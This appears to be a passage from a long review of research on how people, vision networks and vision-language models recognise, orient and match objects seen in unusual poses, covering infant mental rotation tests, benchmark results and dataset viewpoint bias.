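Infants can't report what they imagine, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a common test, an infant watches a block figure swing back and forth through 240°, then sees either the same figure or its mirror image turn through the remaining 120°. If infants look at the two for different lengths of time, they can tell them apart. Many psychologists have taken such differences as evidence that infants as young as three months can mentally rotate objects.

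In *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, Aubret and Triesch (2025) tested whether a network that never rotates anything could produce the same results. They trained it without labels on about 219,000 videos filmed around real objects, so that it learned to represent successive views of an object similarly. To imitate the infant test, they compared each test view with the views already shown to the network and kept the closest match. The match was usually closer for the original figure than for its mirror image, as long as the test views were within about 20° of the familiar ones. Most of the infant studies used gaps in that range. Even comparing the pictures pixel by pixel gave a similar pattern.

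In another kind of test, an experimenter covers a toy on a turntable, turns it and uncovers it. Children aged 14 to 16 months look longer if the toy has ended up in the wrong orientation. Aubret and Triesch trained a version of the network to estimate the rotation between two views in a single pass, without simulating the steps in between. With common objects, this version distinguished the right outcome from the wrong one almost every time. With block figures and their mirror images, it failed once the rotation exceeded about 10°.

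The network also failed at the adult task. When it compared single views of block figures, it favoured the correct figure over the mirror image only for rotations below about 50°, and this preference weakened almost linearly as the angle grew (correlation −0.96). Comparing views can therefore produce performance that worsens steadily with angle, so that pattern alone doesn't show that adults use mental rotation. The case for mental rotation depends on adults also answering correctly at large angles.

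Aubret and Triesch claim only that the usual tests can't establish mental rotation in young children, not that children lack it. Their network probably saw more objects from more sides than an infant does. Aubret and Triesch recommend testing children with block figures and angular gaps of more than 20°, where simple comparison no longer works.

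## How do people and models compare on the same images?

Most experiments on people used different pictures and tasks from those on networks, so the error rates aren't directly comparable. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) gave people and networks the same renders and the same question. With enough time, people correctly identified nearly every rotated object, while five leading vision networks were correct about two thirds of the time. When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to about the networks' level.

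### The images and the task

The researchers took 3D models of 51 ImageNet categories from Sketchfab, an online library. Each object had to have a clear upright position and look different from different sides, which ruled out pens and balls. They rendered each object without a background, upright and in 180 random orientations. They showed the renders to Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the network that had done best in Abbas and Deny's tests.

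The final set had up to three pictures of each of 51 objects: one upright, one in an unusual pose that EfficientNet had named correctly, and one in an unusual pose that it had named wrongly. EfficientNet was right about six of the objects in all 180 orientations, so those six had no picture of the third kind, and the set had 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 images.

Viewers chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The wrong label was EfficientNet's prediction or, if that prediction was correct, usually its second-ranked label. For example, one picture of a stretcher came with the labels "stretcher" and "matchstick".

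Twenty-four people took part. Twelve saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed immediately, a technique called backward masking that interrupts the brain's work on the image. The two labels appeared only after the noise. Each person saw 49 of the images, and never the same object in two poses. Afterwards they went through the same images again with no time limit and with the labels on the screen from the start, taking about two seconds per image.

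The five vision networks were SWAG, ViT, Swin, BEiT and ConvNeXt. Each network's answer for an image was whichever of the two labels it scored higher. The researchers left out EfficientNet because they had used its answers to choose the images.

### Accuracy with and without a time limit

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
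| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Even the best of the five networks, SWAG, fell from 100% to 70.1%. The networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects tilted by only 10°, so the artificial look of the renders does not explain the drop. People's few errors on upright objects were probably wrong key presses and misunderstood labels.

With only two labels to choose from, lucky guesses hide part of the effect of time. Someone who recognises a share k of the objects and guesses on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so

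k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this estimate, people recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with no time limit, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds. They recognised about 80% of the upright objects at 40 milliseconds, so rotation cut their accuracy at that time limit by about half.

The improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds is the clearest evidence that time matters, because the procedure was otherwise the same. The condition without a time limit also differed in that people had already glimpsed each picture once and could examine it with the two possible answers in view. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make little difference because the task was so easy without a time limit.

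### Did the choice of images favour people?

The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because a network had failed on them, and the wrong labels were ones a network had scored highly. Both choices could make the test harder for networks than for people. To check, the researchers looked separately at the poses that EfficientNet had classified correctly. The five networks averaged 80.0% on these, and the best reached 82%, while people with unlimited time were right almost every time. Selecting poses that a network got right should favour networks, so image selection can't fully explain the gap.

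On the poses that EfficientNet had got wrong, the five networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. These poses are over-represented in the test by Ollikka and colleagues, making up 47% of the rotated images, whereas the failure rate they cite for EfficientNet on random poses is 14.5%. If the share were 14.5%, the networks' average would be about 76% instead of 67.1%. This estimate is rough because the 14.5% comes from a different set of objects. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the poses EfficientNet got wrong and those it got right, so the close match between networks and people at 40 milliseconds depends partly on the mix of images.

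In a separate experiment, reported in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) systematically rotated 176 objects in depth and showed them to 15 people for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The people chose among 16 categories and were more accurate than the networks at every angle. People and networks both did worse when objects were turned to the side, and worse still when objects were seen from above or below.

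### Vision-language models

Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have since superseded. Six received each image with a written question and the two labels as options. The seventh, SigLIP, is a successor to CLIP and scores how well each label matches the image.

| Model | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
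| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

A model that guessed on all 96 rotated images would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, at the other end of the range, scored 1.2 percentage points below people with unlimited time, or about one image. The researchers left a few images out of Gemini's score because its safety filter blocked them.

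Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78% on the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified. Gaps of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between Gemini and the Claude models is far too large for wording to explain.

Gemini may have succeeded because it could use the labels to reinterpret the image. A person who can't make sense of a picture may recognise a stretcher once "stretcher" appears as an option, and a model that receives the image and the labels together might do something similar. The vision networks couldn't do this, because they scored all 1,000 ImageNet categories without being given the two options.

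Claude 3 Opus received the labels in the same way as Gemini and did no better than guessing, so having the labels isn't enough to score well. SigLIP did about as well as GPT-4o, even though models of its type turn the picture into numbers before comparing it with any label. This suggests that a model can get a fairly high score without reconsidering the image after seeing the labels. A direct test would be to have a model describe the object before it learns the two options.

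The other explanation is training data. Gemini may have trained on more images, or on more pictures of objects in unusual positions. It may also have trained on pictures of these objects, since the 3D models were available online. The researchers made the rotated renders themselves, so Gemini would probably have seen the objects before but not the exact test images. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to show whether any of this happened. Training seems to explain the differences among the seven models better than the labels do, since all seven received the labels.

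### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced *error consistency* to measure how much two observers' errors overlap. The measure applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each observer was right or wrong on each image.

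If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the images equal to

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the share actually observed is c_obs, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they overlap less.

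Suppose two observers are each right on 70% of images. By chance, they would both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so c_exp is 58%. If they are actually either both right or both wrong on 75% of images, then κ = (0.75 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.40. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement.

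Ollikka and colleagues compared the five vision networks with people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. No single person saw every image, so the researchers combined the twelve people into four groups of three, whose members between them saw every rotated image once. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's errors. People's errors also varied more between groups than the networks' errors did between networks.

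The κ values are imprecise. Klein and colleagues list this study among several that reported no confidence intervals for κ. They calculate that a 95% interval can span 0.2 even with 400 images, and with 96 it would be about twice as wide. The study's significance test (p = 0.0004) also treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although they involve only five networks and four groups of people. However, people and networks were almost equally accurate, which makes κ easier to interpret than when observers differ greatly in accuracy.

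Guessing also lowers people's κ. If two people recognise the same 40% of the objects and guess independently on the rest, each with an overall accuracy of 70%, they will agree on 40% + 30% = 70% of images. Their κ is then (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or only about 0.29, even though they find the same objects hard. A network gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so two networks can have a κ close to 1.

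The comparison between the two groups of poses is therefore better evidence of a real difference between people and networks. The five networks scored 26 points lower on poses that had fooled EfficientNet than on poses that had not, despite their different designs and training. People's average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, and guessing would not have hidden a difference as large as the networks'.

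*Beyond accuracy* had reported a similar pattern for silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with swapped textures. Networks were more consistent with one another than people were, and on two of these three kinds of picture the consistency between networks and people was close to zero. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give a reason for caution about the finding that networks are more consistent with one another than people are. They used brain recordings and networks' internal representations to estimate how strongly each image pointed to one category over another, and then correlated these estimates. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between monkeys and 43 networks. The networks resembled one another about as closely as the monkeys did, so by this measure they aren't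 unusually alike.

The same kinds of view seem to be hard for both people and networks. In Al-Tahan and colleagues' study, the accuracy of participants and networks fell in a similar pattern as objects turned, though their errors on individual images had little in common. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make Object Recognition Harder* (2016) reports similar agreement between two early networks and 89 people who saw pictures briefly. It compares changes in position and size, rotation in the picture plane, and rotation in depth.

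Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on an object's overall structure when they see it only briefly, while networks rely more on details such as the pattern on a jellyfish. All five networks chose "matchstick" for the stretcher, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, whereas three of the four people who saw it for 40 milliseconds chose "stretcher". With one picture of a jellyfish, all five networks were right, but three of the four people chose "lampshade". The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and they note that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture separately from its structure.

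### Why does extra time help people?

Extra viewing time also helps people recognise objects in photographs, including objects in ordinary poses. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, collected about 200,000 judgements on 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, which people saw for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. They defined a photograph's minimum viewing time as the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers named the object correctly. Models also did much worse on photographs with long minimum viewing times, although CLIP's performance dropped less than that of most models. What people do with the extra time might therefore help with several kinds of difficult image.

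Ollikka and colleagues discuss three possibilities. People may gather more evidence, since signals in the brain are noisy and some kinds of visual information arrive later than others. Later stages of the visual system may send signals back to earlier ones (recurrence or feedback). Or people may move their eyes to look at different parts of the object.

Eye movements can explain only part of the benefit of longer viewing. As Mayo and colleagues point out, people typically need about 250 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so they had time for only one fixation at both 40 and 150 milliseconds. Eye movements may have contributed to the later rise from 88.4% to 98.9%, but not to the earlier rise from 69.8% to 88.4%.

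Feedback fits the timing better. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people looked at 24 pictures of everyday objects, each followed by a mask either 17 or 600 milliseconds later. The brain's representations of the objects began to differ between the two conditions roughly 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and differed most at about 200. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because an early mask is thought to disrupt feedback but leave the first forward wave of signals intact.

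The brain may not need feedback for every kind of rotation. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026) showed people 60 objects at eight in-plane angles. They trained a program to identify the objects from brain activity at seven of the angles and tested it on the eighth. The program did better than chance using activity from less than 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and best using activity from about 200 milliseconds. When pictures appeared 20 times a second instead of five, brain activity carried less information about the objects but still carried some. Rotation in depth, which hides surfaces, may need more processing than in-plane rotation.

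None of this shows that the extra time goes into mental rotation. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of 'Stopped Processing'* argues that a viewer would not know which way to turn an object before identifying it. It suggests that people may instead be slower to name tilted objects because they double-check the orientation after recognising them. That might explain some of the delays in the older naming experiments, but probably not the errors at 40 milliseconds, because interrupting a check that comes after recognition should not stop people from choosing the right label.

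The five vision networks pass each image through a fixed series of layers and can't spend longer on a difficult one. If feedback helps people, adding it to networks might make them more robust. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people on objects that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled. Feedback brought networks closer to human accuracy, but no more than extra layers did.

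The amount of processing may be what matters, and feedback may let a brain reuse the same areas instead of needing more of them. Consistent with this, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) found that a network without feedback needed more of its layers to settle on the right answer in the shape comparisons that took people longest. Neither of these two studies tested naming familiar objects in unusual poses.

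### Upside-down objects made of points

Networks might fail on rotated objects because a flat picture leaves out depth and hidden surfaces, or because they rely on texture. *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2025) removed both possible causes by using point clouds. Each object was a set of up to 1,024 points on its surface, with no colour or texture. The networks received the 3D coordinates of every point, so no part of an object was hidden. People watched the points rotate about a vertical axis for three seconds and then chose among ten categories, such as chair, lamp and piano.

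Fifty-five people saw the objects upright, and another 47 saw them upside down. The researchers also removed some of the points to make recognition harder. They compared people with two networks, DGCNN and Point Transformer. DGCNN describes each point by comparing it with similar points. Point Transformer also reduces the number of points from layer to layer, so its later layers describe larger parts of the object.

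When objects were upright and most of the points were present, the networks were close to people in accuracy. With only 20% of the points, people scored 86.4% and Point Transformer 87.1%, but DGCNN fell to 48.6%. Turning the objects upside down lowered accuracy for people and both networks. People remained more accurate than both networks, and Point Transformer's accuracy fell less than DGCNN's.

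Missing depth and misleading texture therefore can't be the only reasons networks struggle with unusual poses. A simpler explanation is the training procedure. Fu and colleagues varied the size, position and number of points during training but do not mention turning the objects over. Inversion changes the height coordinate of almost every point, so both networks probably received combinations of coordinates unlike any in their training. People in the inverted group had presumably seen overturned chairs and cups before. They also had three seconds to look, far longer than the exposures that lowered accuracy in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment.

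## How do the models of 2025 and 2026 handle pose?

Most recent research on pose concerns vision-language models, and much of it no longer tests whether they can name objects. The research covers three abilities that are easy to confuse. *Naming* an object means giving the right label whatever its pose. *Stating* its pose means saying which way it faces or how far it has turned. *Relating* views means working out whether two pictures show the same object from different sides, or what an object would look like from another side.

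A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If a classifier's internal representation were perfectly invariant to pose, the classifier could name a bus in any pose, but the representation would contain no information about how the bus was turned. Names are also little help in relating views. Knowing that four pictures all show valleys doesn't help someone pick out the familiar one. A low score for stating pose or relating views is therefore not evidence that a model misnames rotated objects.

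### Can current models name rotated objects?

A limited literature search found no tests of how well the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 families, or their immediate predecessors, name objects in unusual poses. Their performance can't be inferred from older models' scores, which varied too much from model to model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on rotated objects, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing.

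There is some indirect evidence about image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for another program to use. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces Meta's encoder of that name, compares encoders by training one new layer on top of each to name ImageNet categories. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, SigLIP 2 and an encoder called PE did better than ViT-22B, the strongest network trained on labelled pictures. But ObjectNet scores also depend on clutter and on the labels, as Borji showed, so it is unclear how much of the newer encoders' improvement has to do with pose.

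*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, correctly described a photograph of a herder standing in front of horses, but not after the photograph was rotated. The background was rotated too, and a single picture is little evidence of how often Gemma 3 fails.

The best evidence on 3D changes is older. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, started from ordinary photographs instead of 3D models. Their program cuts the main object out of a photograph, builds a 3D version of it with a generative model, turns, shifts or resizes it, and blends it back into the scene. The program then searches for a range of these changes that mislead a chosen model, much as ViewFool does for viewpoints. Another network scores how natural each picture looks, which makes the search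 less likely to settle on garbled images.

The table shows results for GPT-4o and OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. OpenCLIP named the objects in 300 ImageNet photographs, while GPT-4o answered questions about a different set of pictures.

| Pictures | OpenCLIP, naming | GPT-4o, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.0% | 75.4% |
| Random 3D changes | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| Drawn from the region found by search | 54.0% | 50.7% |
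| Centre of that region | 18.0% | 50.3% |

Random changes alone lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 35 percentage points. That drop includes the effects of rotation, changes in position and size, and any damage from the reconstruction, because the 98.0% is for untouched photographs. The damage may have been considerable, since GPT-4o rated the pictures from the search at only about 2.5 for realism on a five-point scale, even with the naturalness network in use. GPT-4o's own drop may also have occurred because moving an object can change the right answer to a question about the scene.

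To check that the 3D changes themselves mattered, Ruan and colleagues recreated them with 12 real objects and filmed the results. OpenCLIP correctly named every object in its natural position and none in the generated pictures. It was right on 51.3% of the 3,807 video frames. Real changes in position and orientation therefore caused errors, but about half as often as the generated pictures did.

### Can models say how an object is turned?

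*RotBench* (2025) rotates whole photographs and tests whether models can tell if they are upright, upside down or on their side. Models from OpenAI and Google almost always recognized upright photographs. On upside-down ones, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right more than 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash were right about half the time.

With step-by-step reasoning, the Gemini models got better at recognising a 90° turn and worse at recognising a 270° turn, while the GPT models did the opposite. This trade-off suggests that reasoning changed how often a model gave each answer more than it improved the model's ability to tell the two turns apart.

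*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests rotation in depth with OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions. It uses photographs of 73 household products on a turntable, taken every 5°, and leaves out objects that look the same from many sides, such as vases. In the main tasks, a model receives two photographs of one object and has to determine whether the object has turned, whether the turn is small, medium or large, or what the exact angle is. The angle is always 0°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 135°, 150° or 180°.

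| | Has it turned? | Small, medium or large? (guessing: 33.3%) | Exact angle, multiple choice (guessing: 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 88.9% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 53.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 42.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.9% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Nine open models, average | 84.2% | 39.2% | 19.6% |

The models are even worse at judging size than the comparison with guessing suggests. Three of the nine angles count as small (0°, 30° and 45°), three as medium and three as large. Imagine a model that can tell only whether the object has turned at all. If it answers "small" when nothing has changed and "medium" in every other case, it will be right on all the 0° pairs and all the medium ones:

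1/9 + 3/9 = 44.4%

The open models' average and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are below this figure. Only two of the 12 models beat it: GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that scored 45.7%.

When asked for exact angles, a model can score 2/9, or 22.2%, by answering "0°" when nothing has changed and "90°" otherwise. GPT-4o mini and three of the open models got this score, and their answers came close to that strategy. Wang, Cai and colleagues examined three open models in detail and found that 92% to almost 100% of their answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, though these are correct for only a third of the pairs. The models answered 90° for about 70% of all pairs and were hardly ever right when the true angle was one of the other six. Without the pictures, they still chose 0°, 90° or 180° at least 97.5% of the time, so the preference seems to come from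 their training on text.

People weren't very accurate on exact angles either, but they tended to confuse neighbouring angles, such as 30° and 45°. OR-Bench covers only yaw, with every object upright, so it shows that models have trouble with the most familiar kind of rotation but not how they would do with an object tipped over.

*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of questions with a benchmark called DORI. It has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 67 kinds of object, on topics such as which way a car faces, whether two objects face the same way, and which rotation would make an object face the camera. Each topic has coarse questions about categories and fine ones about angles. The best of 24 models scored 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the fine ones, compared with about 26% and 17% for guessing.

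DORI also includes questions about canonical orientation, which ask whether a picture shows an object the usual way up and, if not, how to correct it. These questions are the most relevant to unusual poses, and models did very badly on them. Qwen3-32B, one of the stronger open models, answered 7.0% of the coarse ones correctly, compared with 34.8% for guessing. A score that far below guessing means the model systematically favoured some wrong answer. It may have too often chosen "cannot be determined", which is an option in every question.

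Some of DORI's scores reflect more than an ability to see orientation. GPT-4o had the best score on the fine questions, 45.0%, but scored 19.0% on the coarse ones, which were supposed to be easier. Several open models' scores also rose or fell a lot when the researchers removed the detailed instructions and worked examples from the questions. Comparisons with people need care too, because the fourteen experts, who scored up to 92%, answered an easier sample of 700 questions with only three options each. The best commercial model was about 20 points behind them on that sample, a smaller gap than the one between 92% and 54.2%.

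### Does the image encoder lose the pose?

In most vision-language models, a language model generates the answer from the image encoder's output. If the encoder discards pose information, the language model can't recover it. Some researchers suspected that CLIP-type encoders do discard it, because they are trained to match images to captions, and captions rarely mention an object's angle.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested whether the image encoders of four open models preserve orientation. They rotated either the whole picture or only the object in steps of 1° and recorded the encoder's output for each angle. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the sine and cosine of the angle from that output. Its average error on angles left out of the fitting was below 3° for every set of pictures. The full models did far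 worse. Given 180 versions of a dog photograph, each rotated by a different angle, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90°" 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL did so 142 times.

The 3° result is weaker support for the encoders than it appears. Gopinath and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each set of pictures, using 80% of the angles, so nearly every test picture differed by only 1° from one in the fitting data. The formula could therefore succeed by interpolating between almost identical pictures. It also failed when the background behind a turned object was turned too. The experiment shows that the encoder's numbers change in a regular way with in-plane rotation, but not that the encoder represents angle in a form that carries over to new pictures.

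Wang, Cai and colleagues ran a stricter test on rotation in depth by fitting their formulas on some objects and testing them on others. Using the encoders' numbers, the formulas detected almost perfectly whether an object had turned. Their accuracy in distinguishing small, medium and large turns was equivalent to getting about 53% of pairs right, slightly above the 44.4% achievable from detection alone. They predicted exact angles even less well. The encoders therefore keep some information about the size of a turn in depth, but this simple method recovers only part of it.

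Wang, Cai and colleagues recovered more information with a more elaborate decoder. They trained a small network, on pictures of other objects from many sides, to convert the encoder's output into a short hint for the language model, such as "medium rotation". With the hint, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small, medium and large turns rose from 40.7% to 66.7%. Its average over all eight OR-Bench tasks rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, higher than GPT-5.4's 54.4%. The researchers had not changed Qwen3-VL-8B itself, so its encoder must already have contained information that the language model was failing to use.

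Even when given the correct hint every time, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged only 65.3%, compared with 81.8% for people, so poor use of the encoder isn't the whole problem either. Some tasks require a model to apply a rotation, for example by choosing the picture that shows an object after a given turn, and knowing the rough size of a turn is not enough for that.

### Can models match two views of the same thing?

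In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models a picture and asked which of four others was the same picture turned by 180°. The models scored between 17.6% and 26.5%, no better than guessing (25%), although this should be the easiest case because turning a picture upside down hides nothing. The test had only 68 questions, and the researchers had chosen pictures whose meaning can change when turned, such as a drawing that shows a different face each way up. These would mislead a model that matched pictures by what they seem to depict.

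The results of their other experiment are harder to explain that way. It used short strings of characters that can still be read upside down, as "61" becomes "19". Six of the models read both the original and the rotated strings correctly more than 90% of the time. But when they saw only the original and had to predict how it would read after a half turn, none was right more than about 6% of the time. Models had similar trouble when they received the strings as text instead of images. Their difficulty therefore seems to come partly from working out the rotation, not only from seeing.

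*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real scenes of a robot at work, filmed by several cameras. In one task, a box marked an object in one camera's view, and the model had to find the same object among the coloured boxes in the other views. GPT-5 was right 29.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5%, compared with 95.0% for people and 17.8% for guessing. In another task, models were given the view from the robot's head and had to choose the view from the camera on one of its grippers at the same moment. GPT-5 was right 44.1% of the time and people 92.2%.

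GPT-5 averaged 56.4% over all eight tasks, while people averaged 91.0%. Tasks such as planning the robot's movements, where GPT-5 scored 79.4%, raised its average a lot. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.7% on planning without seeing any pictures, about twice what guessing would give, so the wording of the options evidently reveals some of the answers. The two matching tasks more directly measure the ability to relate views.

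### Why do less similar options help?

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test, which doctors use to examine patients' spatial memory. A model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks and has to find the same landscape among four pictures taken from another direction. Colours, lighting and other surface details change between the pictures, even when the viewpoint stays the same, so the model has to identify the place by the arrangement of its peaks. Sixteen models and one human observer answered the same 100 questions, 20 for each change of viewpoint.

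| Change of viewpoint | Human observer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | All 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 45° | 90% | 35% | 45% | 32% |
| 90° | 80% | 35% | 50% | 21% |
| 135° | 85% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 180° | 75% | 45% | 45% | 23% |

GPT-5.6 Luna identified every landscape from the direction it had studied, but only 31% from new directions, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 39% from new directions, and the human observer 82%. Larger models were no better at recognizing landscapes from new directions. From the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to the largest, accuracy from the studied direction rose from 30% to 75%, while accuracy from new directions fell from 29% to 20%.

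At 135° the models did worse than guessing, so something was leading them to wrong answers. Frey suggests that they look for a picture resembling the original or its mirror image. The peaks in a landscape appear in reverse order from left to right when seen from the opposite side, so looking for the mirror image would sometimes succeed at 180° but mislead at 135°. The evidence for this is modest, since all 16 models answered the same 20 questions at each angle and tended to fail on the same ones.

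The scores also depended heavily on the wrong options. Frey measured how much two landscapes i and j differ by turning one until it fits the other as well as possible and then averaging the distances that remain between matching peaks:

D(i, j) = min over φ of (1/K) × sum over k of ‖R(φ) p_ik − p_jk‖

Here p_ik is the position of peak k in landscape i, K is the number of peaks, and R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ. In the main test, the closest wrong option typically differed from the right one by 6.8 metres. Frey then replaced the wrong options with landscapes that differed by 31.4 metres, and kept the studied picture, the right answer and the viewpoints the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 39% to 85%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31% to 55%.

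A rough internal map would produce this result. Suppose a model estimates where the peaks are and picks the option closest to its estimate. It will always choose correctly if its estimate is off by less than half the distance to the nearest wrong option. That limit is 3.4 metres in the main test and 15.7 metres in the easier one. A model whose estimates were typically off by 10 metres would often fail the main test and usually pass the easier one.

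Correcting for lucky guesses, as with Ollikka and colleagues' two-label test, makes the change clearer. With four options, the share of answers that a model knows is

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, Gemini 3.8 Flash could solve 19% of the main test and 80% of the easier one, and GPT-5.6 Luna could solve 8% and 40%. Moving the wrong options further away helped both models, so they must have kept some information about the layout that survives a change of viewpoint. The open models gained little or nothing from the same change, and the largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, rose only to 25%, so the new options did not let just any model find the answer from surface appearance.

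The distribution of the models' errors fits the rough-map explanation less well. A model with a rough map should most often confuse a landscape with the most similar wrong option, as the human observer did in 10 of 14 errors, but the models' errors in the main test were spread almost evenly over the three wrong options. However, all three options in that test were fairly similar to the right answer, perhaps too similar for a rough map to rank them.

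### Do encoders recognise the parts of an object from another side?

A model can't relate two views if its encoder represents the same part of an object very differently in each. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven encoders without a language model attached. They stored each encoder's representations of small patches from labelled pictures, such as patches of a sofa or a toilet, then labelled each patch of a new view according to the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area of their union, so 1 is perfect.

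In the easiest setting, the stored pictures covered four directions between 0° and 90°, and the new views lay between those directions. In the hardest setting, all the stored pictures came from 0°, and the new views were up to 90° away.

| Encoder | Easiest setting | Hardest setting | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 96% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 95% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 93% |
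| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 85% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 69% |

DINOv3 did best in both settings and lost very little between them. Lilova and colleagues suggest that its training helps, because it learns from images alone and has to represent altered versions of an image similarly. SigLIP 2 learned mainly from captions, which may do less to make it represent matching parts similarly. But CLIP also learned from captions and kept nearly as much of its score as the DINO encoders, so the kind of training can't fully explain the differences.

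These losses are much smaller than those of the vision-language models on robot scenes and landscapes, partly because the task is easier. An encoder only has to place a patch in the right category, so it can succeed without identifying the particular sofa or measuring how far the camera has moved. The objects also stayed upright, and the scores include the background, which every encoder labelled well.

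## Why do networks fail on poses they have rarely seen?

Networks fail on rare poses partly because of how they learn from their training pictures. Rarity alone can't explain the failures, since most people would recognise a bus on its roof even though few have seen one. Some researchers suspect that networks rely too much on texture and small details.

### Photographers favour a few views

Alcorn and colleagues found that most of the ImageNet photographs closest to their mislabelled renders showed other poses. Inception-v3's answers fit the idea that it had learned only a few views of each object. Its correct answers clustered around a few rotation angles, while its confident errors spread almost evenly over all of them. But the photographs had no pose labels, so they could not count how often each view occurred.

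*Every9D-22M* includes such a count for collections that do have pose labels. It plots the camera's direction on a globe around each object, with the object's top at the north pole. In both ImageNet3D, which has about 86,000 labelled photographs in 200 categories, and the older Pascal3D+, the cameras cluster sharply along the equator, roughly level with the object. Photographs of the tops and undersides of objects are rare in both collections.

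The globe shows only part of the bias, because it leaves out rotation about the line of sight. A bus on its roof, photographed from the side, would count as an equator view, just like an upright one.

To see how this bias affects a model, the researchers trained the same network on different collections and had it estimate each object's rotation. The table gives the share of estimates within 30° of the correct rotation. HANDAL is a collection of hand-held objects, such as tools, in 17 categories.

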